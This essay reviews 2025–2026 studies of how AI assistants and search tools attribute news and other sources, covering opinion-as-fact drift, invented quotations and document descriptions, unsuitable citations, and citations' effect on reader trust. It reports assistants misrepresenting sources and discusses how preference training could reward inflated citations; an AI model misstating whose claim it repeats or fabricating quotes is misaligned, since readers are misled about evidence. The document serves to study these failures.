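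## From 2025: news answers that turn opinion into fact

The claims in a journal article usually have the same standing, but a news article can mix claims of several kinds. Suppose a newspaper reports that a Senate hearing lasted three hours and quotes a senator who calls TikTok a danger to the country. The newspaper vouches for the length of the hearing and the accuracy of the quote, but not for the senator's opinion. If an AI system links to the report and writes that TikTok is a danger to the country, it presents that opinion as a fact reported by the newspaper. A support check can miss this error because nearly the same words appear in the article.

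### What a newsroom vouches for

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists faults to look for in AI answers, based on the distinctions that journalists draw. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, wrote it with one of its members, the BBC. All the examples in this table come from the toolkit.

| Source | Who stands behind the claim | An AI answer that got it wrong |
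|---|---|---|
| News report | The newsroom, as of the day of publication | Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC page from 2006 |
| Quoted speaker | The speaker; the newsroom vouches only for the quotation | Copilot stated as fact a politician's praise of NATO membership in a Czech Radio interview |
| Opinion or satirical column | The columnist, who may not mean it literally | Perplexity used a satirical column to explain why people dislike Tesla, without mentioning the satire |
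| Syndicated copy, which an outlet republishes from a news agency | Mainly the agency | Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from agencies |
| State or company source | A government or firm with a stake in the matter | Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy to answer how long Putin has been president |

A state source can be useful, and the Kremlin's website is a good guide to the Kremlin's official position. But RTBF's evaluator pointed out that the cited pages didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office, so a reader needed to know who had written those pages.

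Crediting a syndicated report to the broadcaster that republished it, rather than the news agency that wrote it, needn't raise or lower the claim's standing, since the two may be equally reliable. But if an answer links to three outlets that all carry the same agency report, a reader may mistake one source for three independent confirmations. Greenberg found a similar effect in medicine, where review articles multiplied the apparent support for a few laboratory papers.

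### Finding the original publisher

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify the publisher of a text (*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Columbia Journalism Review). The researchers took excerpts from 200 articles, ten chosen at random from each of 20 news publishers. They gave every excerpt to eight tools and asked for the headline, original publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, two versions of Perplexity, two of Grok, DeepSeek Search, Copilot and Gemini.

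The researchers used only excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search. Even so, the AI tools invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. They seldom declined to answer when they couldn't answer correctly, and the paid products gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations of that publisher's work.

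The test covers only one part of a source's standing, which is who published the text. It can't show whether the tools inflate that standing, because a wrong answer can also lower it, as when a tool credits a famous newspaper's article to an obscure site that copied it. Few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from, and a tool that fails at this might still correctly describe a page it found through its own search. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and in those cases declining to answer would have been acceptable.

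### The broadcasters' study

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a test closer to ordinary use. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four AI assistants, in 14 languages. Most of the questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The researchers didn't choose them to trip up the assistants.

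A team of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. Optional local questions brought the total to about 3,000. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, added editorial opinion, and whether the answer clearly separated opinion from fact. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Opinion and fact |
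|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 6% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 6% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 6% |

The first two columns depend heavily on Gemini. Without it, the sourcing rate falls from 31% to 18%, and about a third of answers have a significant issue of any kind. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or that a reader couldn't check, for example by crediting a broadcaster and linking to someone else. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

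The column for opinion and fact comes closest to measuring standing. In one answer, Copilot stated as fact that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's account, and several economists had disputed it.

Other answers credited a claim to someone with more authority than its real source. ChatGPT attributed the description of a minerals deal as "balanced and fair" to Ukraine's president, although the cited report correctly attributed it to a minister. On bird flu, Gemini referred to "expert consensus from the BBC News and other health authorities", but the BBC is a news organisation that reports what health authorities say. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster, yet concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't made one.

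Some errors lowered a source's standing instead of inflating it. Gemini counted the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's "critics", which turns a news organization that has to be impartial into a party to the dispute and could damage trust in it. The study has no separate counts for the two directions, so it can't show a net shift. The guide's list also omits the opposite mistake, in which an answer presents an established fact as someone's opinion.

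### What the 6% covers

The rate for opinion and fact is based on 176 answers with significant problems. Another 474 had lesser problems of the same kind, which brings the share with any such problem to 24%. In 107 of the 176, the problem involved material from the broadcaster whose journalists rated the answer.

The 6% probably understates how often answers blurred opinion and fact on contested subjects, because several questions left little room for opinion, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU doesn't break the 6% down by question, but it does give the share of answers with any significant issue other than sourcing. That share was 9% for the World Cup question and 40% for the question of whether Orbán was a dictator.

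The study also counted some misstatements of standing under other categories. Among answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content, 6% had a significant problem with editorial opinions that seemed to come from the broadcaster. ChatGPT, for example, credited RTBF with the view that Trump's methods for setting tariffs were "simplistic" and "flawed", words RTBF hadn't used. The sourcing category includes satire that an assistant treated as ordinary reporting. Adding these rates would count some answers twice, so the total for standing is unknown.

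Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with the quotation's accuracy. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and appears to have made up two others. Readers take quotation marks to mean that a particular person said those exact words, so an invented quotation makes the system's own text look like firsthand evidence.

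The share of answers rated as having a significant opinion-and-fact problem ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, with about 120 answers in most sets. Chance is unlikely to explain such a gap. The assistants may have worked better in some languages, but the EBU accepts that some journalists may have been stricter than others. Each broadcaster's team checked the significant problems its journalists had reported. This would have removed some false alarms, but nobody describes an equivalent search for errors the journalists had missed.

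The broadcasters also had a stake in the outcome, because they were judging how AI companies use their journalism. The EBU then used the results to call on regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favoritism between products but not a general bias against AI. The journalists didn't apply the same scale to news written by people, so there is no human error rate for comparison.

The instructions may have caused some of the false attributions. Every question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible." The EBU tentatively suggests that Gemini responded by mentioning the broadcaster in its text without finding a suitable page. People who ask about the news without such a request might see fewer answers that begin "According to the BBC".

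### Attribution drift

Hagar and colleagues called the central error "attribution drift from opinion to statement". Their test resembles a reporter's research on a large file of documents. In July and August 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions about sets of 10, 100 or 300 documents on the proposed TikTok ban. The full set consisted of 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The broadest question asked for the main arguments for a ban. The narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

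Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools seldom invented people or numbers. More often, they misrepresented the documents in one of two ways.

The senator's opinion that became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers is an example of attribution drift. In other cases, a tool took concerns someone had expressed in a news article and stated them in its own voice. Some answers kept a hedge, such as "is seen as", but left out whose view it was. Readers can tell that such a claim is open to doubt, but not whether it came from a judge, a lobbyist or a rival company.

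The tools also invented descriptions of the documents. Besides the article supposedly "written for a general audience", one answer described a court filing as "intended for legal practitioners", with no basis in the text. These errors show that a system can make up information about a source's type, and it could describe a preprint as a peer-reviewed study in the same way. The invented descriptions don't necessarily inflate authority; if anything, "written for a general audience" makes an article sound less expert.

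Existing tests might have missed both faults. Hagar and colleagues started with a published classification of errors, with categories such as wrong numbers and confused dates, but almost everything they found fell under "miscellaneous". They then sorted that group by theme.

The study is better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they do. One researcher rated all the answers, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. All the documents concern a single topic, and the paper has no separate counts for attribution drift and invented descriptions. NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made errors in two of 15 answers, compared with ten of 25 for the other two tools combined. With so few answers, chance could explain the gap, and the tools differ in more than their citations.

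The paper is also inconsistent about which tool gave only ten answers. According to the methods section, it was ChatGPT, which couldn't accept 300 documents. But the results section lists errors in four of ten answers for Gemini and six of 15 for ChatGPT. Both rates are 40%, so they stay the same if the two names were swapped. If only the totals were swapped, the rates become 60% for ChatGPT and 27% for Gemini.

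The paper's other numbers suggest that its results section switched Gemini and ChatGPT. Five errors made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 errors. Gemini averaged four errors per faulty answer, NotebookLM three and ChatGPT 1.5. If Gemini had six faulty answers, NotebookLM two and ChatGPT four, the total is 24 + 6 + 6 = 36. With the Gemini and ChatGPT counts reversed, as in the results section, the total is only 31.

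### The audits of 2026

The news audits of 2026 are more favorable to AI, but most of them measure something else. The largest, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), examined the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. It collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets. A language model split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the other 14.7%. Edge did best, with 88.3% supported, and Chrome worst, with 76.6%.

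Xia and colleagues conclude that AI summaries are more accurate than earlier manual audits suggested. But they scored sentences, while the EBU scored whole answers, so the two error rates aren't directly comparable. The 90 summaries they examined by hand contained 880 sentences, about ten each. If each sentence had an independent 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, about 22% of summaries would contain at least one contradiction. The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers. The two measures still differ, since a contradiction can be trivial and the EBU's journalists checked answers against the known facts as well as the sources. But the gap between the studies is much smaller than the figures of 2.5% and 20% suggest.

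This audit measures support but doesn't score attribution separately. Its results therefore can't show how the judge treated a sentence that stated a senator's opinion as fact when the article had the same words in quotation marks. The task also rules out errors in choosing a source, because the browser works from an article the reader has already opened.

The summaries were also calmer than the articles. 56% of the articles that expressed anger received a less angry summary, and about a third of those with a political slant received a more neutral one. The summaries may be fairer, or their calmer tone may hide attribution drift. For example, "The app poses security risks" is calmer than "The senator called the app a menace", but it no longer attributes the claim to the senator. Testing this would require counting how many quoted opinions were still attributed to their speakers in the summaries.

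The American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handle state propaganda. They turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into questions. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. According to Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did.

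The NPR test relates to standing indirectly. An answer that explains Ukraine's supposed motives treats a Kremlin claim as established fact, so a chatbot that rejects the premise avoids a serious form of authority inflation. But it can still misdescribe the sources it uses to debunk the story. Doing well on false stories also doesn't show that a chatbot will identify the speaker when a politician's claim is merely disputed.

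Citing a dubious outlet is a separate fault. In the EBU's 2025 study, ChatGPT and Copilot answered a question about President Zelensky's clothes using a Czech website that the Czech army's secret service had designated as a source of Russian disinformation. Such an answer may be entirely accurate, but its link to that website looks the same as a link to Czech Radio.

In the NPR test, AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Many people see these summaries without choosing to use a chatbot. The EBU left out Google's summaries because they often didn't appear for current news questions, so the 2025 rates don't cover them.

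Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, comes closest to repeating the EBU's approach. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on five criteria. One of these, transparency, covers whether the chatbot distinguishes fact from opinion, along with uncertainty, the quality of sources and the admission of limits. The transparency score therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots present opinion as fact.

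Many of the chatbots' answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Several also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it, much like a legal tool that cites a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction.

In a separate analysis, the charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims. This test of accuracy suggests that the NPR result may not extend to every kind of falsehood, even when a fact-check is already online.

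### How far the 2025 rates still hold

The EBU's 45% figure includes answers whose facts were correct but whose links were missing, so "AI gets the news wrong 45% of the time" was a loose description of the result even in 2025. It is also out of date as a statement about the AI systems of December 2026. The free version of ChatGPT in the study ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already replaced with a version of GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report.

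The 31% figure for sourcing is the least likely to still be accurate. Gemini accounted for 57% of the significant sourcing problems, and many of these involved missing or mismatched links, which a company can reduce by changing how the product displays its sources. A new version of Gemini alone could therefore have changed the overall rate a great deal.

The rate of problems distinguishing opinion from fact may also have fallen. The BBC ran an earlier round of the test in December 2024, and the share of answers it reviewed with a significant problem of this kind dropped from 12% in that round to 3% in the second. The change in product versions can't easily explain the improvement, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free ones. The change in questions may explain part of it, since the BBC added its own to the shared set and the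 second round had fewer fast-moving stories. The 3% also covers only the BBC, and the average for all the broadcasters in the same weeks was twice as high.

There is less reason to think the error has disappeared. When rewriting scientific findings as news, two of the three 2026 models that Belem and colleagues compared made the findings sound more certain more often than they made them sound less certain. Dropping "the senator said" is a similar change because it removes a few words that limit a claim and leaves a shorter, smoother sentence.

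Repeating the EBU's opinion question with current models would show how much has changed. The comparison would need roughly 750 answers in each round to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 6% from one of 3%. The 2025 study had more than three times that many. Finding enough of the journalists' time would be harder, because checking a single answer sometimes took them several hours.

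## From 2025: how citations affect readers' trust

An inflated label does harm only if readers believe it. The most direct test would show two groups the same AI answer and link, except that one group would read "a blog post claims" and the other "a study found". No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments test whether readers trust a text more when they think a person wrote it, and whether they trust an answer more when it has citations.

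### Labels for human and AI authors

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested how source labels affect trust in comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. One group saw no label, while the others saw labels attributing the comments to a person, an AI system or a mixture of the two. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, the average trust rating was 3.69 for comments labeled as human and 2.88 for comments labeled as AI. Comments with no label scored 2.71. The effect may be smaller in ordinary reading, because this analysis leaves out people who didn't take in the label.

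In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with machine learning expertise three versions of research abstracts: the original, one edited by a language model and one written entirely by the model. They couldn't reliably tell the versions apart, but their beliefs about who had written an abstract still affected how credible they found it.

These results make it plausible that readers would trust "a study" more than "a blog", but they don't show it. Readers may overlook "a study found" because it is part of the sentence, whereas an author label is separate from the text.

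### What a citation adds

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came from GPT-4 and were cut to at most three sentences. Depending on the group, an answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when hovered over. Some participants got addresses that a Google search had found for the finished answer, while others got random addresses from someone else's questions. Participants then rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

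Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first citation raised trust, but the next four added so little that chance could explain the increase. The software looked for citations after the answers were written, so even the relevant ones had not been used to produce them.

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that citations raised trust even when they were random. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effect, because they don't report a direct comparison of all the answers with random citations and those with none. Their regression, which adjusts for age, education and similar traits, gives a gain of 0.394 points for having citations and a loss of 0.268 if they are random, for a net gain of about 0.13. Using the unadjusted group averages with the same loss gives a net gain of about 0.26. They also treat the 3,040 ratings as independent,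 although each participant gave about ten, which makes all the differences look more certain than they are.

A much larger experiment supports the main result but finds a smaller effect. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 American adults and showed them Google AI Overviews answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. One group saw the answers with clickable references and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a seven-point trust score.

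References raised the score by 0.09 points, a small effect but probably a real one. When Li and Aral reshuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, about 3% of the shuffles produced an effect that large. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Only three of the nine questions showed a significant increase when analyzed individually.

Li and Aral also tested faulty references. They replaced one link with a broken link for five questions, and with a working but irrelevant link for two. They left out the other two questions because Google's answers were already faulty. The answer about fighting inflation, for instance, cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

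The bad links lowered trust by 0.02 points, a difference that chance could explain. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid, and they call this a "veneer of rigor". But only one link in each answer was bad, so the result is weak evidence about answers in which every link is bad. The margin of error also includes a loss of about 0.05 points, half of what the references had added. The estimate for irrelevant links alone is so imprecise that the true loss could be bigger than the entire gain.

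Another group saw answers highlighted in green where Google had found similar content online and in orange where it had found conflicting content or none. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than references raised it. Participants rated answers with only orange marks 0.34 points below answers with both colors. That may be a sensible response to a warning, but it also means a company that tells readers which claims have weak support can expect them to trust its product less.

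Both experiments took place in March and early April 2024, when AI search was new to many people. About a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used it. Experience may not matter much, since frequent users responded to references about as strongly as everyone else.

### How often readers check

A reader who opens the link can discover that "a study" is a company's blog, but participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Even this count is generous, because hovering over a citation number counted as checking. More than half of the participants who saw five citations checked at least once, compared with a quarter of those who saw one.

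Trust was lower when participants checked citations. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so. When participants checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. However, a bad citation didn't make participants noticeably more suspicious of later answers.

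Surveys give higher figures, which depend heavily on who answers. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people say they consistently click through from AI search answers to the sources, while 28% say they rarely or never do.

Two reports on the institute's 2026 survey of news audiences give different figures for how often people click from chatbots to original sources because they use different denominators. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents always or often click through, compared with 19% for search engines. The journalism network GIJN gives 42%, which is a share of chatbot users only. The figures are consistent, since about 10% of the public gets news from chatbots each week, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%. The Decoder's subheading, "almost nobody clicks",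 therefore mostly reflects how few people use chatbots for news. Chatbot users who click are also more likely than search users to do so to verify a fact or check the source.

The AOP, a British association of online publishers, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 1,000 people. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users say they would click at least one media link in an answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode. The AOP's members lose advertising income when readers don't click, and the association uses the survey to argue for better terms from AI companies. This interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason for caution, as is the survey's reliance on what people say they would do.

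*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that, in the same survey, trust in an answer was above 90% among people who completely trusted the source it cited, around 25% among those who were neutral and around 10% among those who completely distrusted it. Reeves concludes that citing a respected publisher raises trust in the whole answer. But this is a correlation, and people who trust the news in general may also be more willing to trust a chatbot.

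AOP's *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (2026), a website notice about that article, adds that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking if they trust its source. If so, readers would be least likely to check the answers that overstate a source's standing.

### When the cited outlet takes the blame

A false attribution can also damage trust in the source. The EBU and BBC study found answers that credited broadcasters with opinions they had never expressed, and a reader who spots the mistake may blame the broadcaster. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, 42% of adults in a BBC survey trust the original news outlet less if an AI answer about its reporting contains errors.

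Secondhand accounts of this survey disagree. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, says 42% of British adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. heise online's version is more convincing because it lists trust in summaries separately, at "more than a third". Even so, the 42% is self-reported, and the BBC, as a publisher, has an interest in the result. Nobody has shown an outlet's actual reputation falling after an AI system misquoted it.

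### What users vote for

Developers pay attention to what users prefer, and users of one large website preferred answers with more citations. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes on the site between March and May 2025. A user asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side, and could vote for the better one.

The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a formula for estimating strength from the results of paired contests. In simplified form:

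P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + β·d))

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two systems, and d is the normalized difference between their answers in some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. If β is zero, the feature makes no difference.

The number of citations had a coefficient (β) of 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, an answer one unit ahead on this scale would win about 55% of the time.

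Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. The β was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so by the same calculation either kind would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

Users may not have been rewarding the irrelevant links themselves. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and users also preferred longer answers (β = 0.334). The "irrelevant" category also includes citations for claims that depart only slightly from the source. But the votes show little sign that users penalized citations for failing to support their claims.

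Answers that cited community platforms such as Substack or social media such as TikTok did slightly better than average, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, so readers didn't simply favor prestigious sources. One explanation is that Wikipedia is poorly suited to questions about recent events. None of these figures measures how an answer described its sources.

### How a preference could enter a model

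Many developers train chatbots on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will choose. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. If raters like a feature for poor reasons, the chatbot can learn to produce more of it.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Users choose answers with more citations, including irrelevant ones | Shown, as a correlation |
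| A reward model trained on such votes learns the same preference | Inferred; Miroyan and colleagues suggest training reward models on their data but don't do it |
| Raters prefer "a peer-reviewed study found" to an accurate "a preprint reports" | Not tested |
| Chatbots on the market inflate their sources because of such ratings | Inferred |

Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer the sentence about the magnesium drink that begins "A peer-reviewed study found" to the one that begins "A preprint reports". A reward model that matches these choices would score the first sentence higher by ln(55/45), or 0.20. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behavior. If the weight of that penalty is 0.1, and training reaches its theoretical optimum, the odds of the inflated sentence rise by a factor of e^(0.20/0.1),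 about 7.4. A chatbot that had used the two sentences equally often would now use the inflated one 88% of the time. Real training falls short of this optimum, and thousands of other comparisons pull the model in other directions.

The same arithmetic would reduce inflation if raters preferred more cautious wording, and they might. In the study by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, most participants who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests", but they knew they were comparing wordings. A rater who sees two complete answers and doesn't open the links can't tell when a cited "peer-reviewed study" is a preprint.

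Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining predicted preferences with objective measures, such as whether each citation supports its claim. That could remove the reward for irrelevant links, but an answer can still pass a support check while calling a blog post "research".

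## 2026: whether the right kind of source was cited

An answer that copies a medical claim from a personal blog gets full marks for support, even though the blog is a poor source for the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CiteTrace, a dataset that also scores whether the answer cited the right kind of source.

### Three scores for each citation

The 11,200 questions come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with 400 from each of 28 communities. Seo and colleagues picked communities where a good answer takes expertise, companies gain from influencing the answer, and the person asking has a real decision to make. These included medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity answered every question between 26 March and 9 April 2026. The models could search the web and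 were not told which sources to prefer.

The answers contained about 1.27 million citations. Seo and colleagues used a crawler to try to download every cited page, then dropped citations with unreadable pages or unusable text, leaving 761,495. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then sorted the questions, pages and citing sentences into categories, which determine three scores from 1 to 5 for each citation. A score of 1 or 2 is a failure.

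The purpose score compares what the question asks for with why someone published the page. If the question asks for a single fact, a page meant to inform scores 5 and a page meant to sell something scores 1. An opinion piece also scores 1 for a factual question, but 5 for a question that invites opinions.

Suitability depends on the page's subject and its type of publication. The full grid has ten subjects, including these four:

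| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Programming and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums get a 5 for programming because developers test one another's solutions there. Seo and colleagues set these values, then had ten specialists in each subject rate the same combinations. The specialists' consensus always differed from the grid by less than two points.

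Fidelity is how accurately the citing sentence reflects the page:

- 5, supported: the page contains the claim.
- 4, amplified: the sentence is more certain or more general than the page.
- 3, contradicted: the page argues the opposite.
- 2, misattributed: the page has related content, but the claim belongs to a different context.
- 1, fabricated: the claim isn't on the page at all.

The pass mark is generous. A sentence that turns the page's "may" into "does" counts as amplified and passes with a 4, and one that reverses the page's conclusion counts as contradicted and passes with a 3. Both pass because a reader who opens the page can at least find the claim discussed there. Amplified citations made up 7.1% of the total and contradicted ones 1.1%.

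One of the medical questions was why people should avoid exercise after giving blood. Suppose one answer cites a health agency and another cites a runner's personal blog, and both pages explain that exercise could make a donor dizzy:

| Score | Health agency | Personal blog |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (an informative page for a question that seeks an explanation) | 5 | 5 |
| Suitability (a medical page from this type of publisher) | 5 | 1 |
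| Fidelity (the page contains the claim) | 5 | 5 |

The two answers differ only in suitability. If the first answer added a statistic that isn't on the agency's page, its fidelity could fall to 1, and each answer would then fail on one score. In the actual test, Claude Haiku 4.5 cited a fitness app's blog for this question, and its answer got the same three scores as the one citing the runner's blog.

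### Faithful answers from weaker sources

Of all the citations, 30.6% failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on purpose. About a fifth failed on suitability alone, so a test limited to fidelity would have passed them. The models that did well on one of the two main scores tended to do badly on the other:

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations to official bodies | Citations to blogs or social media |
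|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 12.8% | 31.8% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro (Perplexity) | 18.0% | 31.5% | 13.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 12.3% | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 41.8% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 19.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.2% | 31.2% | 13.0% |

On pages about health, law and money, 38.3% of citations failed on suitability, compared with 21.1% for all other subjects. Part of this gap comes from the grid, which gives every type of publication at least a 3 for everyday life, shopping and travel, and social or workplace topics, so citations on those subjects can't fail. Leaving those subjects out raises the comparison figure to about 31%.

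The grid also scores suitability by the subject of the page, regardless of the subject of the question. If an answer to a medical question cites a lifestyle blog that the judge files under everyday life, the citation scores 4.

### The model or the search system

Seo and colleagues report that differences between providers explain 88 to 96% of the variance in citation quality. For suitability, they calculated the share from sums of squares, a measure of how far scores spread around their average:

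provider share = between providers / (between providers + between models of the same provider)

44,370 / (44,370 + 1,823) = 96%

The 96% is a share of the variation between models, which is only about 4% of the total variation in suitability. Most of the variation is among a single model's own citations. So models from the same company resemble each other, but knowing the company helps little in predicting whether a particular citation is suitable.

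The resemblance does point toward the search system, which models from the same company share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is larger than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its suitability failure rate was about the same (31.7%). Perplexity's reasoning model had far fewer fidelity failures than its ordinary one (18.0% against 34.1%), but slightly more suitability failures. This pattern makes sense if which pages are available depends largely on the search system, and how they are used depends on the model.

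The model probably affects the choice too, because GPT-5 mini had nearly twice GPT-5's rate of suitability failures. Models from one company may also share training and instructions that affect which results they cite. Seo and colleagues accept that their data can't separate these causes, since outsiders can't hold a commercial search system fixed while changing the model.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, came closer with DeepSeek, which has no search of its own and accepts outside tools. Their benchmark scores cited pages on eight qualities, including relevance, accuracy, neutrality, freshness and the reputation of the site. They gave two search tools, Tavily and Gensee, to two versions of DeepSeek and concluded that the version without reasoning did best of all if it had the better tool. But the totals in that comparison don't follow the formula behind the paper's main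 ranking. Applying that formula to the eight published scores gives these results out of 100:

| Version of DeepSeek | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 79.0 | 85.4 |
| With reasoning | 85.6 | 83.4 |

A different search tool improved the sources by about six points for one version and made them slightly worse for the other. The reasoning version with the weaker tool did as well as the non-reasoning version with the stronger one. In one shopping question, Tavily's results covered only some of the buyer's requirements, and the reasoning version searched again for the rest. *SourceBench*'s corresponding author also works for Gensee, so an independent repeat would be useful.

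The main ranking covers 3,996 pages that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, and the other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4. Jin and colleagues tuned their LLM judge on 45 pages graded by people and then measured its accuracy on what appear to be the same pages. Even on those pages, its freshness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.91 points out of 5, so the order of the closely ranked systems means little.

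GPT-5's lead is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with CiteTrace's finding that the model favors reputable sources. However, its pages were slightly less relevant than those from an ordinary Google search (3.92 against 3.95 out of 5). That may help explain the trade-off in CiteTrace, if a model that favors official pages sometimes cites one that doesn't quite contain the claim.

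### How far to trust the CiteTrace figures

GPT-4o mini's fidelity labels agreed well with the majority label from three human raters on 200 citations (κ = 0.86). But the raters worked from the same extracted sentences as GPT-4o mini, so this comparison can't detect mistakes in the extraction.

The scoring of Claude may have a serious flaw. Seo and colleagues meant to score the part of each answer that relies on the source. But for Claude they list the field "cited_text", which contains text from the cited page, according to Anthropic's documentation. If they scored that field, they were partly comparing pages with themselves, which would make Claude look more faithful than it is. In the question about giving blood, the sentence scored for Claude matches the fitness blog exactly, except for one introductory word.

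For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, the study scored the last two sentences before each citation marker. These can include a claim that the citation wasn't meant to cover, which would make those models look less faithful, so some of the variation between providers could come from the different extraction methods. The trade-off still appears among the other eight models when Claude is excluded, but those models come from only four companies, a small sample.

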